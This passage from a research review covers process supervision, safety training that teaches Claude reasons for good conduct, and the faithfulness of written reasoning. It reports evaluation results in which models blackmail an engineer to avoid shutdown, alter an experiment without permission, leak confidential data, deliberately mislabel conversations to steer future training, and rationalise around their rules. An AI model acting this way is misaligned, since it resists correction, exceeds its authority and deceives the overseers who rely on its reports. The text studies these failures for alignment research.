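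TIPS supports the same view. Its 3,200 outcome labels contain at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, which is hardly enough to describe how to check a mathematical argument. The training also depended on what the model could already do. When Fan and colleagues had a model give its labels without writing out its reasoning first, its score for locating mistakes rose by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it reasoned first. The training labels were the same in both cases, but without the written reasoning the model had little useful behaviour for the reward to reinforce.

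Pretraining on internet text could serve the same purpose for a large language model as worked solutions did for Tsilivis and colleagues' parity networks. The reward would then make the model use what it had already learned.

The argument from the number of bits is not decisive, though, because the model also gets information from the problems it reads and the attempts it generates, and training with rewards can build on that information. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that a small transformer can learn to follow a chain of links from rewards for the endpoint alone, if enough of the training problems are easy. Bai and colleagues' multiplication networks learned to use the running sum starting from random weights, so they had no earlier ability to draw on. Neither case involves a pretrained language model, but they show that simple feedback can sometimes produce a new procedure.

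The best evidence for new abilities in pretrained models comes from repeated attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. If training only makes a model use its best method more often, single-attempt accuracy should rise a lot, but pass@k for a large *k* should change little, because the untrained model would also have found that method given enough attempts. Liu, Xu and colleagues measured pass@k for up to 128 attempts and report that supervising even one random token per solution improved students in all nine pairs. In three of them, it beat full supervision at 128 attempts.

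But 128 attempts can miss a method that the model rarely uses. If an untrained model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, its chance of solving it within 128 attempts (pass@128) is only 12%. If training raises its success rate to 5%, pass@128 rises to 99.9%, even though the model already had the method before training.

It is similarly unclear why the 8B student outperformed its 4B teacher. The student can't have copied the extra ability from the teacher, so it must have already had that ability or developed it in training. Liu, Xu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They suggest that correcting a single important token may be enough because of the student's "substantial pretrained knowledge and existing reasoning capabilities".

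For pretrained language models, the evidence so far favours the view that small amounts of process supervision draw out abilities the model already has. The same amount helps some models a lot and others not at all, and what a model could do beforehand seems to matter more than the number of labels. An intermediate possibility is that training combines existing components into a procedure the base model never carried out. This fits Ward and colleagues' finding that a reasoning model backtracks by using a direction already present in its base model. Accuracy and pass@k can't distinguish this from drawing out an existing procedure, so researchers would have to look for the procedure inside the model before and after training.

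## Safety training: teaching a model the reasons for good conduct

A program can't check a model's conduct against an answer key, as it can with answers to math problems, and developers can't list every situation in which a model might do harm. A model can also learn a rule that fits the examples of good conduct in its training data but fails in other situations. Some developers therefore add written reasons for good conduct to that data as process-level supervision.

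Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this approach on Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Their main test places the model in invented dilemmas where a harmful act would serve its goal. In one, the model handles a company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It could threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the shutdown. In other dilemmas, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. According to Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

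### More ethical reasoning in similar dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues first generated dilemmas much like those in the test and collected Claude's responses to them. A language model then removed every response in which Claude took the harmful option, leaving about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens). Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced its average misconduct rate across the three kinds of dilemma only from 22% to 15%.

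*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result with another model, Llama 3.3 70B. Training on synthetic transcripts of an AI agent at work made the model leak confidential information more often, and removing the harmful actions from the transcripts before training made no meaningful difference.

Kutasov and colleagues then added instructions to the system prompt, the text that sets up a model's role, collected new responses, and deleted the instructions before training. The most effective instructions told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. With these instructions, Claude discussed ethics and values at greater length, and training on those responses worked far better.

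| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Repeating some of these comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset gave similar results, so the improvement from 15% to 3% doesn't come from having more examples.

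It may not come entirely from the reasons either, because the weaker dataset also contained some. In one of its transcripts, an AI system that inspects boats refuses to sabotage a competitor because doing so would compromise its integrity. The comparison is therefore between a dataset with less ethical reasoning and one with more.

The extra instructions could also have changed much besides the reasoning. Anthropic's full report describes fresh responses written under instructions that favour transparency and human control, and these may differ in what Claude does, how cautious it is and which alternatives it suggests. Anthropic's shorter account instead describes the better responses as rewritten to include deliberation, which might have left the chosen actions unchanged.

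The weaker dataset also differed in that its responses were Claude's ordinary ones, so apart from the filter, training on them mostly taught the model to do what it already did. Responses written under unusual instructions differ from the model's normal output throughout, so training on them changes more. To isolate the effect of the reasons, one could delete them from the better responses, keep the actions and train a second model on what remains. Kutasov and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

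The prompts in the training data also matter. Training reduced misconduct more when highly aligned responses followed instructions to stop at nothing. These examples show good conduct even where the prompt encourages the opposite, which may teach the model to resist pressure regardless of how well the responses explain the reasons for that conduct.

### Giving advice on someone else's dilemma

In the smallest dataset in the table, a user asks Claude for advice about an ethically ambiguous situation, where the user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude doesn't have to act and has no goal of its own at stake.

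In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act more freely. The current rules require human approval for any measure that could affect more than 10% of network capacity, and attackers are exploiting the delay. Claude declines to recommend a new threshold. It explains that the choice depends on details of the grid it doesn't know and should involve the people responsible for operations. It suggests ways to speed up approval, such as agreeing in advance on responses to particular attacks.

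The researchers produced these conversations in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave, into sections.
2. They generated situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and the stakes are fairly high.
3. Claude drafted the prompt for each situation.
4. Claude reviewed the prompt and improved it.
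5. Claude answered under a system prompt that encouraged responses in line with the constitution.
6. Claude compared the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

Leaving out step 4 raised misconduct from about 1% to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6, the final rewrite, raised it to 19%, barely better than no training. The topics were the same without the rewrite, so choosing the right topics was not enough. The instructions in step 5 also had little effect on their own at this dose. But the rewrite could change the advice, its quality and its reasons at once, so this result doesn't show which of the three was responsible.

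Kutasov and colleagues report a 28-fold reduction in training tokens, since 3 million tokens of advice gave the same improvement as 85 million tokens about similar dilemmas. The reduction is smaller if we count examples. The conversation about the power grid, which they picked at random, has roughly 1,200 tokens. If that is typical, the advice dataset has about 2,500 conversations. Transcripts in the larger dataset average 3,000 tokens, so it has about 28,000 of them, or 11 times as many. Neither figure includes the effort of writing the constitution or the computing time for drafts that Claude later replaced.

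Training on the advice also helped in a broader range of situations. In Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, one model probes another for many kinds of bad behaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the test didn't reduce misconduct in this assessment, but the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of it.

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a similar result with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers trained the model on single-turn conversations, mostly difficult requests for advice, in which it displayed traits they wanted. It improved to varying degrees on four quite different tests. One uses agentic dilemmas like Anthropic's, and another checks whether a model playing a therapist will endorse a client's delusions over a long conversation. The researchers recommend saving the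 best model for reviewing and rewriting responses, but they didn't test that step separately, and they didn't test the reasons separately from the behaviour.

### Documents and stories about the model's principles

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude misbehaved because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat. They thought that in an unfamiliar setting with tools and a dramatic plot, the model might rely on what it had learned about how AI systems behave from its pretraining data, including science fiction. In a version of the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

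To change those expectations, they trained base models, which have only had pretraining, on synthetic documents before teaching them to chat. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution and were written as blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts. Others were stories about AI systems that behave well, and they narrated how the character makes decisions. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large dataset of both kinds reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

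One version of the story dataset had over 300 million tokens, about a hundred times as many as the advice dataset, and still left the blackmail rate at 25%. The comparison is only rough because the two approaches started from different models. It is also unclear which feature of the stories matters. Kutasov and colleagues wrote many of them to show good mental health, such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, but they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work as well.

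Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which Kutasov and colleagues take as a sign that the models had partly internalised it. Google DeepMind's experience is a reason for caution, because its early models could list the desired traits after training on documents but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Training on documents also repeatedly damaged the models' other abilities. This can distort the tests, since a model that can no longer send emails can't send a blackmail threat either, so researchers have to check that good conduct isn't just the result of lost abilities.

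In another experiment, misconduct in the dilemmas fell faster when Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the conversations used for reinforcement learning. The tools were useless for the user's request, and the requests didn't change. This supports the idea that part of the original problem was a lack of variety in the training situations, which more examples of conduct, even without reasons, could also address.

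### What would show a changed way of deciding

All the reasons in these chat datasets were in text addressed to the user. Kutasov and colleagues turned off extended thinking, the separate reasoning that Claude can write before it responds, and measured the model's conduct. After training on advice, the model listed five options in the blackmail scenario, rejected threats as coercion and accepted the shutdown. What it wrote and did clearly changed, but this doesn't establish whether its decision depended on the reasons it wrote.

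Transfer to unfamiliar situations is some evidence that the decision procedure changed. A rule such as "don't exploit an affair mentioned in an email" would fit the blackmail test, but a model could hardly learn it from advice about power grids. How much the test differs from the training data therefore matters more than the number of test scenarios. But several different procedures would still transfer. The model might weigh the harm to Kyle, defer to whoever is in charge, or become more cautious whenever a situation looks like an ethical test.

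The advice dataset is also closer to the test than its subject suggests. To generate it, the researchers told Claude they were worried that a model might take extreme action to advance its interests, and asked for relevant principles. The training did transfer to tools and autonomous action, but the researchers chose the principles with this kind of failure in mind.

A stronger out-of-distribution test would use cases in which the possible procedures lead to different choices. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, did this with simple agents that had to pick the odd object out of a group. In training, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn the reward by using any one of the three features. Some agents also had to predict explanations of why a choice was right or wrong,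 and these explanations only ever mentioned one feature.

In the test, a different object was unique for each feature. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature. Agents trained on explanations chose by the feature in their explanations more than 85% of the time. Both groups trained with the same objects and rewards, so the explanations must have caused the difference. In related experiments, explanations didn't help when they were unrelated to the scene, or when agents received them as input without having to predict anything.

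Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used a similar design with language models. Midtraining is further training on documents, between pretraining and chat training. Their models assign crews to trading ships in an invented world. One set of documents described assistants that follow a charter that gives priority to qualified crews that have had less work. Another set described assistants that choose the cheapest crew. All the models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice of crew.

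When the principles later disagreed, a 110-billion-parameter model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and one trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The first model kept following the charter even as the price difference grew. This is much better evidence of different decision rules than a low rate of blackmail, because both models were fine-tuned on the same examples and the test was designed to distinguish the rules.

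The effect was also easy to undo. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases where the right answer was the cheapest crew, not the one the charter recommended. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and less often as the price difference grew. Its answers to questions about the charter hardly changed, and its stated preference was still for following rules over making a profit.

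The earlier calculation about rival algorithms helps explain this reversal. Always choosing the cheapest crew fits all 8,192 examples, while always following the charter fits only 98% of them. The other 164 examples contained no reasons, yet they outweighed 190 million tokens of documents about the charter because no other fine-tuning examples distinguished the two rules. In a real system, a few badly chosen rewards could likewise outweigh such documents.

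Principles also transferred weakly to situations without examples. Five of the charter's seven rules appeared in fine-tuning, while the other two appeared only in the documents. Training on the documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The improvement shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of these two rules with general descriptions. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition.

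### Changing the reasons and keeping the rules

Researchers began training language models on explanations well before the current safety work. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) added human-written explanations to a dataset in which a model judges how one sentence relates logically to another. They trained models to use these explanations and to produce their own. The benefits for accuracy were uneven, and Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hase and Bansal that found no improvement from using explanations as training targets in language tasks.

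*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports that an earlier paper, *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), found that models behave better when they learn the values behind a set of rules as well as the rules themselves. The explanation made models less likely to reinterpret the rules in order to break them.

Khursheed and colleagues made a similar comparison and found little difference. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Three rules were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two, preferences for certain cheeses and for America, made it easy to check that training had worked. The first constitution gave no reasons, and the second said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from the preference for America. For example, the model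 was to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

The models learned these reasons. When asked why it preferred an American company, the model trained on the third constitution cited benefits to America, while the model trained on the second cited its constitution. But the three models behaved similarly on tests of honesty and harmful conduct. In agentic dilemmas, the models trained on the first two constitutions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original gpt-oss-20b, and the model trained on the third took them about as often. This slightly favors the value-based reasons, but each constitution had only one training run.

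Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the models trained on a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for gpt-oss-20b after the same reinforcement learning. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal, and the type of reason still made little difference.

Training on a constitution did change what the models wrote before a harmful answer. In 92% of these cases, they wrote that their rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". Without that training, the figure was 34%. The models retained their rules but used their reasoning to get around them. The value-based constitution didn't prevent this, unlike in *Model Spec Midtraining*, which tested models without rewarding them for breaking the rules.

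These findings are compatible with those of Kutasov and colleagues because the two studies varied different things. All three of Khursheed and colleagues' models practised applying their rules to particular cases, and only the justification for the rules differed. Kutasov and colleagues varied how much Claude deliberated about each case. Practice in deliberation could help a lot even if a general justification adds little. The choice of justification may also matter, since loyalty to one country is an odd reason not to hurt people.

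### Whether the gains survive further training

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning after this kind of training, which could erase its effects. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of which were trained on constitutional documents, and then trained each version on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The versions that behaved better at the start remained better behaved. This is encouraging, but the rewards favoured the same conduct as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating.

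*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a less successful experiment at OpenAI. OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which an AI system behaves well, including the system's reasons for rejecting the alternative. It then gave the model reasoning training on maths and programming, but no safety training. The model did better than one that had not been trained on the scenarios when the test questions were close to them, but it did no better on agentic tests.

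A second model was trained on scenarios in which the AI system behaves badly. On most chat tests, it scored about the same as the model trained on good behaviour, and both did at least as well as the model trained without such documents. Blackmail was a partial exception, with the model trained on good behaviour doing better. The researchers suggest that drawing attention to AI safety may have helped, whether the AI in the scenarios behaved well or badly. Kutasov and colleagues used more varied documents, tied them to one named character and followed them with some safety training, and any of these differences could explain why their gains lasted.

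### Conduct in newer scenarios

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Other changes to their training contributed, so the scores don't isolate the effect of teaching the reasons. The test has also become less informative. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that four models from three developers never took the harmful action in 48 runs of two published scenarios, one about blackmail and one about corporate espionage.

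Some models may behave well partly because they recognise a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training had included dilemmas similar to the blackmail test. Suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. Repeating the intervention on a model trained only on advice would help show whether that model's better conduct depends less on recognising tests.

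Lynch and colleagues also searched for new failures, running each model 20 times in each of three main scenarios. In one, a company founder wants help hiding a suspicious payment from investors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never tampered with the company's records and Claude Opus 4.8 did so once, while DeepSeek V4 did so every time. In another, an AI research agent objects to the experiment it has been assigned. None of the Claude models secretly sabotaged the experiment, but Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered it without permission in 13 runs and told the team. In the third, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked confidential safety information in three runs. These rates are a poor way to rank models, because the researchers developed the scenarios by looking for failures in particular models.

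A fourth experiment gives unusually direct evidence about how models decide. A model had to judge conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help maintain a surveillance system. The model was asked only whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, so the right label was "non-compliant". The model was also told that conversations with this label would be used to train future models not to behave as Sonnet had. Under these conditions, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%.

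When the prompt said instead that the "compliant" label would discourage the behaviour, the error rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The conversations and the correct labels were the same, so the stated consequence must have influenced the decision. Researchers could test conduct in the blackmail scenario the same way, by changing one fact in the model's stated reasons, such as whether the company has authorised the shutdown, and checking whether its decision changes accordingly.

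The Claude models appear to have acted on their values, but in a way that deceived the people relying on their labels. Stricter instructions greatly reduced the problem. Letting the models decline also helped, but several Claude models still mislabelled up to 26.7% of cases. Judges from other developers made far fewer errors under the original instructions (1% to 14%), although the conversations concerned values that Claude models are especially likely to defend. Lynch and colleagues didn't compare models trained with and without reasons, so the experiment can't show whether training with reasons caused the mislabelling.

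Using models to produce the training data carries a risk. Claude rewrote the answers in the advice dataset, and a language model chose which transcripts of good conduct to keep. If a model changes its judgements according to how it expects developers to use them, its own preferences can enter its successors' training data without anyone noticing.

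## When a model learns the written steps but does not rely on them

After training on advice, Claude rejected blackmail and explained why, but Kutasov and colleagues' tests couldn't show whether its decision depended on the explanation. This question is easier to study with mazes, because a program can check every step a model writes.

### Mazes paired with the wrong search

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained 380-million-parameter transformers from random weights on 500,000 mazes. Each maze is a 30 × 30 grid with walls, a start and a goal. The training text gives the maze, then a trace of a search for the goal, then a correct path.

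The traces come from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells to explore and repeatedly takes the one with the lowest *g* + *h*, where *g* is the number of moves from the start and *h* is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. It closes that cell and adds its free neighbours to the list. With the start at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), the first cell has *g* = 0 and *h* = 1 + 2 = 3. The trace records every cell that A\* adds or closes, with its *g* and *h*. A checker can replay the trace and reject it if, for example, it enters a wall or closes a cell never on the list.

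A second group of networks trained on the same mazes and correct paths, but each maze came with a trace from a different maze. A third group trained without traces.

| Training text | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Correct paths, mazes with long corridors | Correct paths, cave-like mazes | Valid traces among correct answers, same kind of maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | – |
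| Correct trace and path | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Another maze's trace and path | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0% |

When the training mazes were less regular, models trained on swapped traces did much better on new mazes of the same kind than models trained on correct traces (89.1% against 56.2%). Repeating the training from different starting weights gave a similar result (86.8% against 64.9%).

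A trace from another maze contains no information about the path through this one, so the improvement over training on paths alone can't come from following a written search of this maze. The network must work out the path from the maze itself. The trace may help by giving it thousands of extra tokens, and so thousands of extra passes through its layers, before it has to output its first move. Learning to predict searches of similar mazes may also teach it something useful about mazes in general. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

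Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set of 50,000 mazes. Accuracy fell as the share of swapped traces rose, then recovered as that share approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness in traces. This makes sense if a network trained on a mixture can't distinguish in advance between traces that are worth using and those that aren't.

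These results don't prove that the networks trained on *correct* traces ignored them, because nobody edited those traces to see whether the path changed. There are some signs that the trace and the path were only loosely connected. In about 8% of these networks' outputs across all the test mazes, the trace was a legal search but the network gave a different path from the one the search found. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only 52% to 62% of correct paths came after a valid trace. But validity is a strict standard, since one bad line invalidates a trace of several thousand tokens, and a network could still rely on the rest.

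Rewarding correct paths could make them less likely to come with a valid trace. For the networks trained on correct traces of the less regular mazes, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the other kind of maze, that share rose slightly.

Results were different for a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, which Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned on 50,000 mazes with traces written in English. They describe the results as largely consistent with their main finding, but on mazes with long corridors, accuracy was 99.3% with correct traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 78.2% with paths alone. The content of the traces clearly mattered on these mazes, and irrelevant traces were no better than none. On the cave-like mazes, paths alone did best. The result from small networks is therefore a reason to be cautious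 about what an accuracy gain can prove, but it does not show that trace content never matters.

### Right answers before right steps

Reliance on written steps may also change during training. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers from random weights on individual facts about 1,000 invented entities and on questions that combined several facts about 900 of them. They tested the networks on the same kind of question about the other 100. Some networks learned to give only the answer, and others learned to write the intermediate facts first.

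| Task | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, steps then answer | Steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest or smallest of three | 91% | 96% | 95% |
| Sort three entities | 18% | 92% | 99% |
| Follow two relations in a row | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Find the entity that meets two conditions | 0% | 1% | 93% |

Writing steps also made learning faster. With the smallest amount of combined data, networks that wrote steps reached half their final accuracy at finding the largest of three after about 16,000 training updates, compared with 120,000 for networks that didn't. Following two relations took the networks that wrote steps fewer than 3,000 updates.

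In the last task, the steps list every entity that meets each condition, and the answer is the one entity on all the lists. With the simplest format, the networks wrote the lists perfectly for new entities but gave the right answer only 1% of the time. They had learned to write the steps without learning to use them to find the answer. Adding a step that counted how often each entity appeared hardly helped.

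Pengmei and colleagues define an *unfaithfulness gap*, the share of outputs with a correct answer minus the share with both correct steps and a correct answer. In comparison and sorting tasks, the gap started near zero, grew as the networks began to answer correctly, and closed late in training. Harder versions of the tasks had larger gaps that closed later. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that the networks first find a shortcut to the answer and only later align their steps with it.

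The gap between the answer score and the combined score is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks. Suppose three people's heights are 65, 72 and 68, and the network writes 65, 71 and 68. The trace is wrong but still shows the second person as the tallest, so the network may have used it. Guessing among the three would also produce a gap of up to 33 percentage points without any shortcut. In sorting, the answer score gives credit for partly correct orders and the combined score doesn't, which widens the gap. A better test would be to change the written heights and check whether the answer changes to match.

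Evidence from inside the networks does suggest that training on steps changed the computation. Linear probes could recover the answer only in later layers of networks that answered directly, but at every layer of networks that wrote steps first, as one would expect if most of the computation was finished before the answer began. Pengmei and colleagues also used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Direct answers to comparison and sorting questions depended mainly on activations in the first seven layers. When the networks wrote steps first, no single location stood out for those tasks, but the answer to the two-relation task depended on a clear sequence of activations in the middle and upper layers. The lack of a clear pattern for comparison and sorting is weak evidence, as are other null results from patching.

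### Labelling a hidden step

If a model can write steps without using them, perhaps supervision should apply directly to the hidden computation. Balesni, Korbak and Evans tried this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), with questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" The model has learned that Russ is married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. To answer in one step, it has to identify Hay, the *bridge entity*, internally and then look up Hay's birthplace.

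They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on 693 such invented trios. For 450 of them, training also included the two-hop question, both with and without written steps. For the other 243, training included only the separate facts. The model answered most questions about these 243 correctly when it could write the steps, but was at chance when it had to answer directly.

They then added an auxiliary loss at layer 10 of 32, at the last token of the phrase describing the bridge entity. One version trained the activations there to predict the bridge entity's name. Another trained them to resemble the name's embedding, the vector that represents the name in the model's input. The loss applied to every two-hop question in training, but it covered only 450 different bridge entities.

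Neither version helped. The auxiliary loss reached zero on the training questions but stayed near chance on the others. The model had memorised which name to represent for each trained question instead of learning to look up the spouse internally. In a separate attempt that also failed, Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into the earlier layers and the second facts into later ones, so that the model could retrieve them in the right order.

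The model could sometimes do two-hop reasoning without writing out the steps. It answered some questions directly when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also averaged about 20% accuracy when the first fact was invented and the second came from pretraining, as when asked who created a fictional person's favourite programming language.

### Whether later attempts succeeded

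Even a network that identifies the bridge entity may not use it. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers twice, so the second pass can retrieve any fact that the first can. They trained it on facts about two separate groups of entities, but on two-hop questions about only one group. On two-hop questions about the other group, the first pass gave the correct bridge entity a probability of essentially 1, but only 8.3% of the network's final answers were correct.

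The problem was the format of the activations. They contained the right name but were not very similar to its embedding (a cosine similarity of 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match), and the second pass had learned to look up facts from embeddings. When Fu and colleagues replaced about half of the activation vector with the embedding of the name it predicted, accuracy rose to nearly 100% without further training. The bridge entity was already readable from the activations, so a label that only made it readable would not have helped.

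Fu and colleagues then built this correction into the architecture and reached near-perfect accuracy. But Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that this version answered at most 1.2% of such questions when the facts were written as short sentences. In their account, the network can copy an answer from its first pass, so the single facts stop training the lookup that two-hop questions need. Two of Zhang and Chen's three designs, which pass the bridge entity to the second loop as an embedding, reached 98% to 100%.

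Those networks were trained only on the final answers. Language models learn to predict every token, and under that loss one of the two successful designs fell to zero. After "Russ's spouse's", the next word is a relation such as "birthplace", so the model is trained to predict "birthplace" at the position that should hold "Hay". Removing that one target from the two-hop sentences let all four runs peak at 81% to 98%, though they later dropped to between 1% and 13%. The other design peaked at 78% on average and usually declined too. Progress on hidden two-hop reasoning has thus come mainly from changing the architecture and removing a conflicting target, without labels for the hidden step.

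Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, added a little information about the bridge entities by including training examples whose input and target are the same bridge entity, such as "Hay → Hay". Several kinds of transformer could then answer nearly all two-hop questions in the simplest version of the task, despite having seen no two-hop questions in training.

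However, the networks did not learn to reason in two steps. Lin and colleagues analysed a one-layer model that adds up the scores each input word gives to each possible answer. Training on "Hay → Hay" and on Hay's birthplace, Showing, raises the scores that "Hay" gives to both "Hay" and "Showing". Training on Russ's spouse, Hay, raises the score that "Russ" gives to "Hay". Gradient descent tends to find solutions in which words share structure, so "Russ" also gives "Showing" a higher score directly. GPT-2 networks had similar patterns of scores and, like the one-layer model, became less accurate as the number of possible first relations rose from one to nine.

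When Lin and colleagues kept only some of the identity examples, accuracy was close to the fraction they kept. The examples seem to help with the entities they name but carry over little to others, much like Balesni and colleagues' auxiliary losses.

### Why hidden labels work for some tasks

An auxiliary loss on the running sum did enable Bai and colleagues' networks to multiply. Their labels used the same ten digits and followed one rule for every input, so learning the rule on some numbers helped with others. No such rule predicts that Hay married Russ. A network can fit 450 labels of this kind by memorising them, but this doesn't help with the 451st. The next digit also follows from the running sum by simple arithmetic, whereas a bridge entity is useful only if later layers can look up facts from it in the form the network has learned. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their loss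 rewarded the model for identifying the bridge entity but not for using it.

*SIM-CoT* (2025) requires each hidden step to contain enough information for a second network to write out the corresponding step in words, and discards that network after training. The hidden state therefore holds more information than a single name, but the method still doesn't force the answer to depend on it.

Labels can also come too early. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a network that predicts whether two points in a graph are connected and can look only one link further with each internal step. After one step, it can't determine whether points 12 links apart are connected, so its accuracy should be about 50%. When an extra loss term trained the network to give the final answer after every step, accuracy after one step was 65% to 70%, so the network had learned a statistical shortcut. Even a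 weight of 0.1 on this term reduced accuracy on ten-link paths to chance in every run. The extra labels were correct, but the network could match them only by guessing.

### Reasoning models and unmentioned hints

Researchers can't replay a large model's English reasoning through a checker, so they often plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used this method on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Of the 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 came from the general-knowledge test MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

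Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints included an answer suggested by the user, a visual pattern, metadata and a way to exploit the grader. They influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, or 29% of those with a hint. For these runs, a keyword search and then a panel of three language models checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

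The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models mentioned the user's suggestion in 53.9% of the cases where it influenced them. A model's training method and developer predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did. Young cites an earlier study that found lower rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Differences of this size depend partly on how the runs are scored and which text is examined. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 runs gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and on user suggestions some of them agreed barely more often than expected by chance. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers are also much shorter and leave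 out most of the reasoning.

The problem is not limited to artificial tests with planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on real user prompts and altered versions of them, and found cases where the written reasoning could not be used to predict what the model did. Tools for examining the model's internals were no better than the transcript at identifying which explanations were accurate.

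A hint test can show that a model left something out of its written steps, but it does not show that the model ignores them. A model could omit that the user suggested answer B and still depend on everything else it wrote. A low rate of mentioning hints also does not show that training on steps failed, since most training data contain no examples of admitting such influences. Penalising what a model writes can change the text more than the behaviour, which is one reason the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers not to train written reasoning to "look nice".

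### When the answer needs the written steps

Defenders of reading a model's reasoning reply that when a model can't plan a complicated action internally, it has to plan it in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that written reasoning is a valuable but imperfect way to notice an intent to misbehave. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes two studies in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well, but also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

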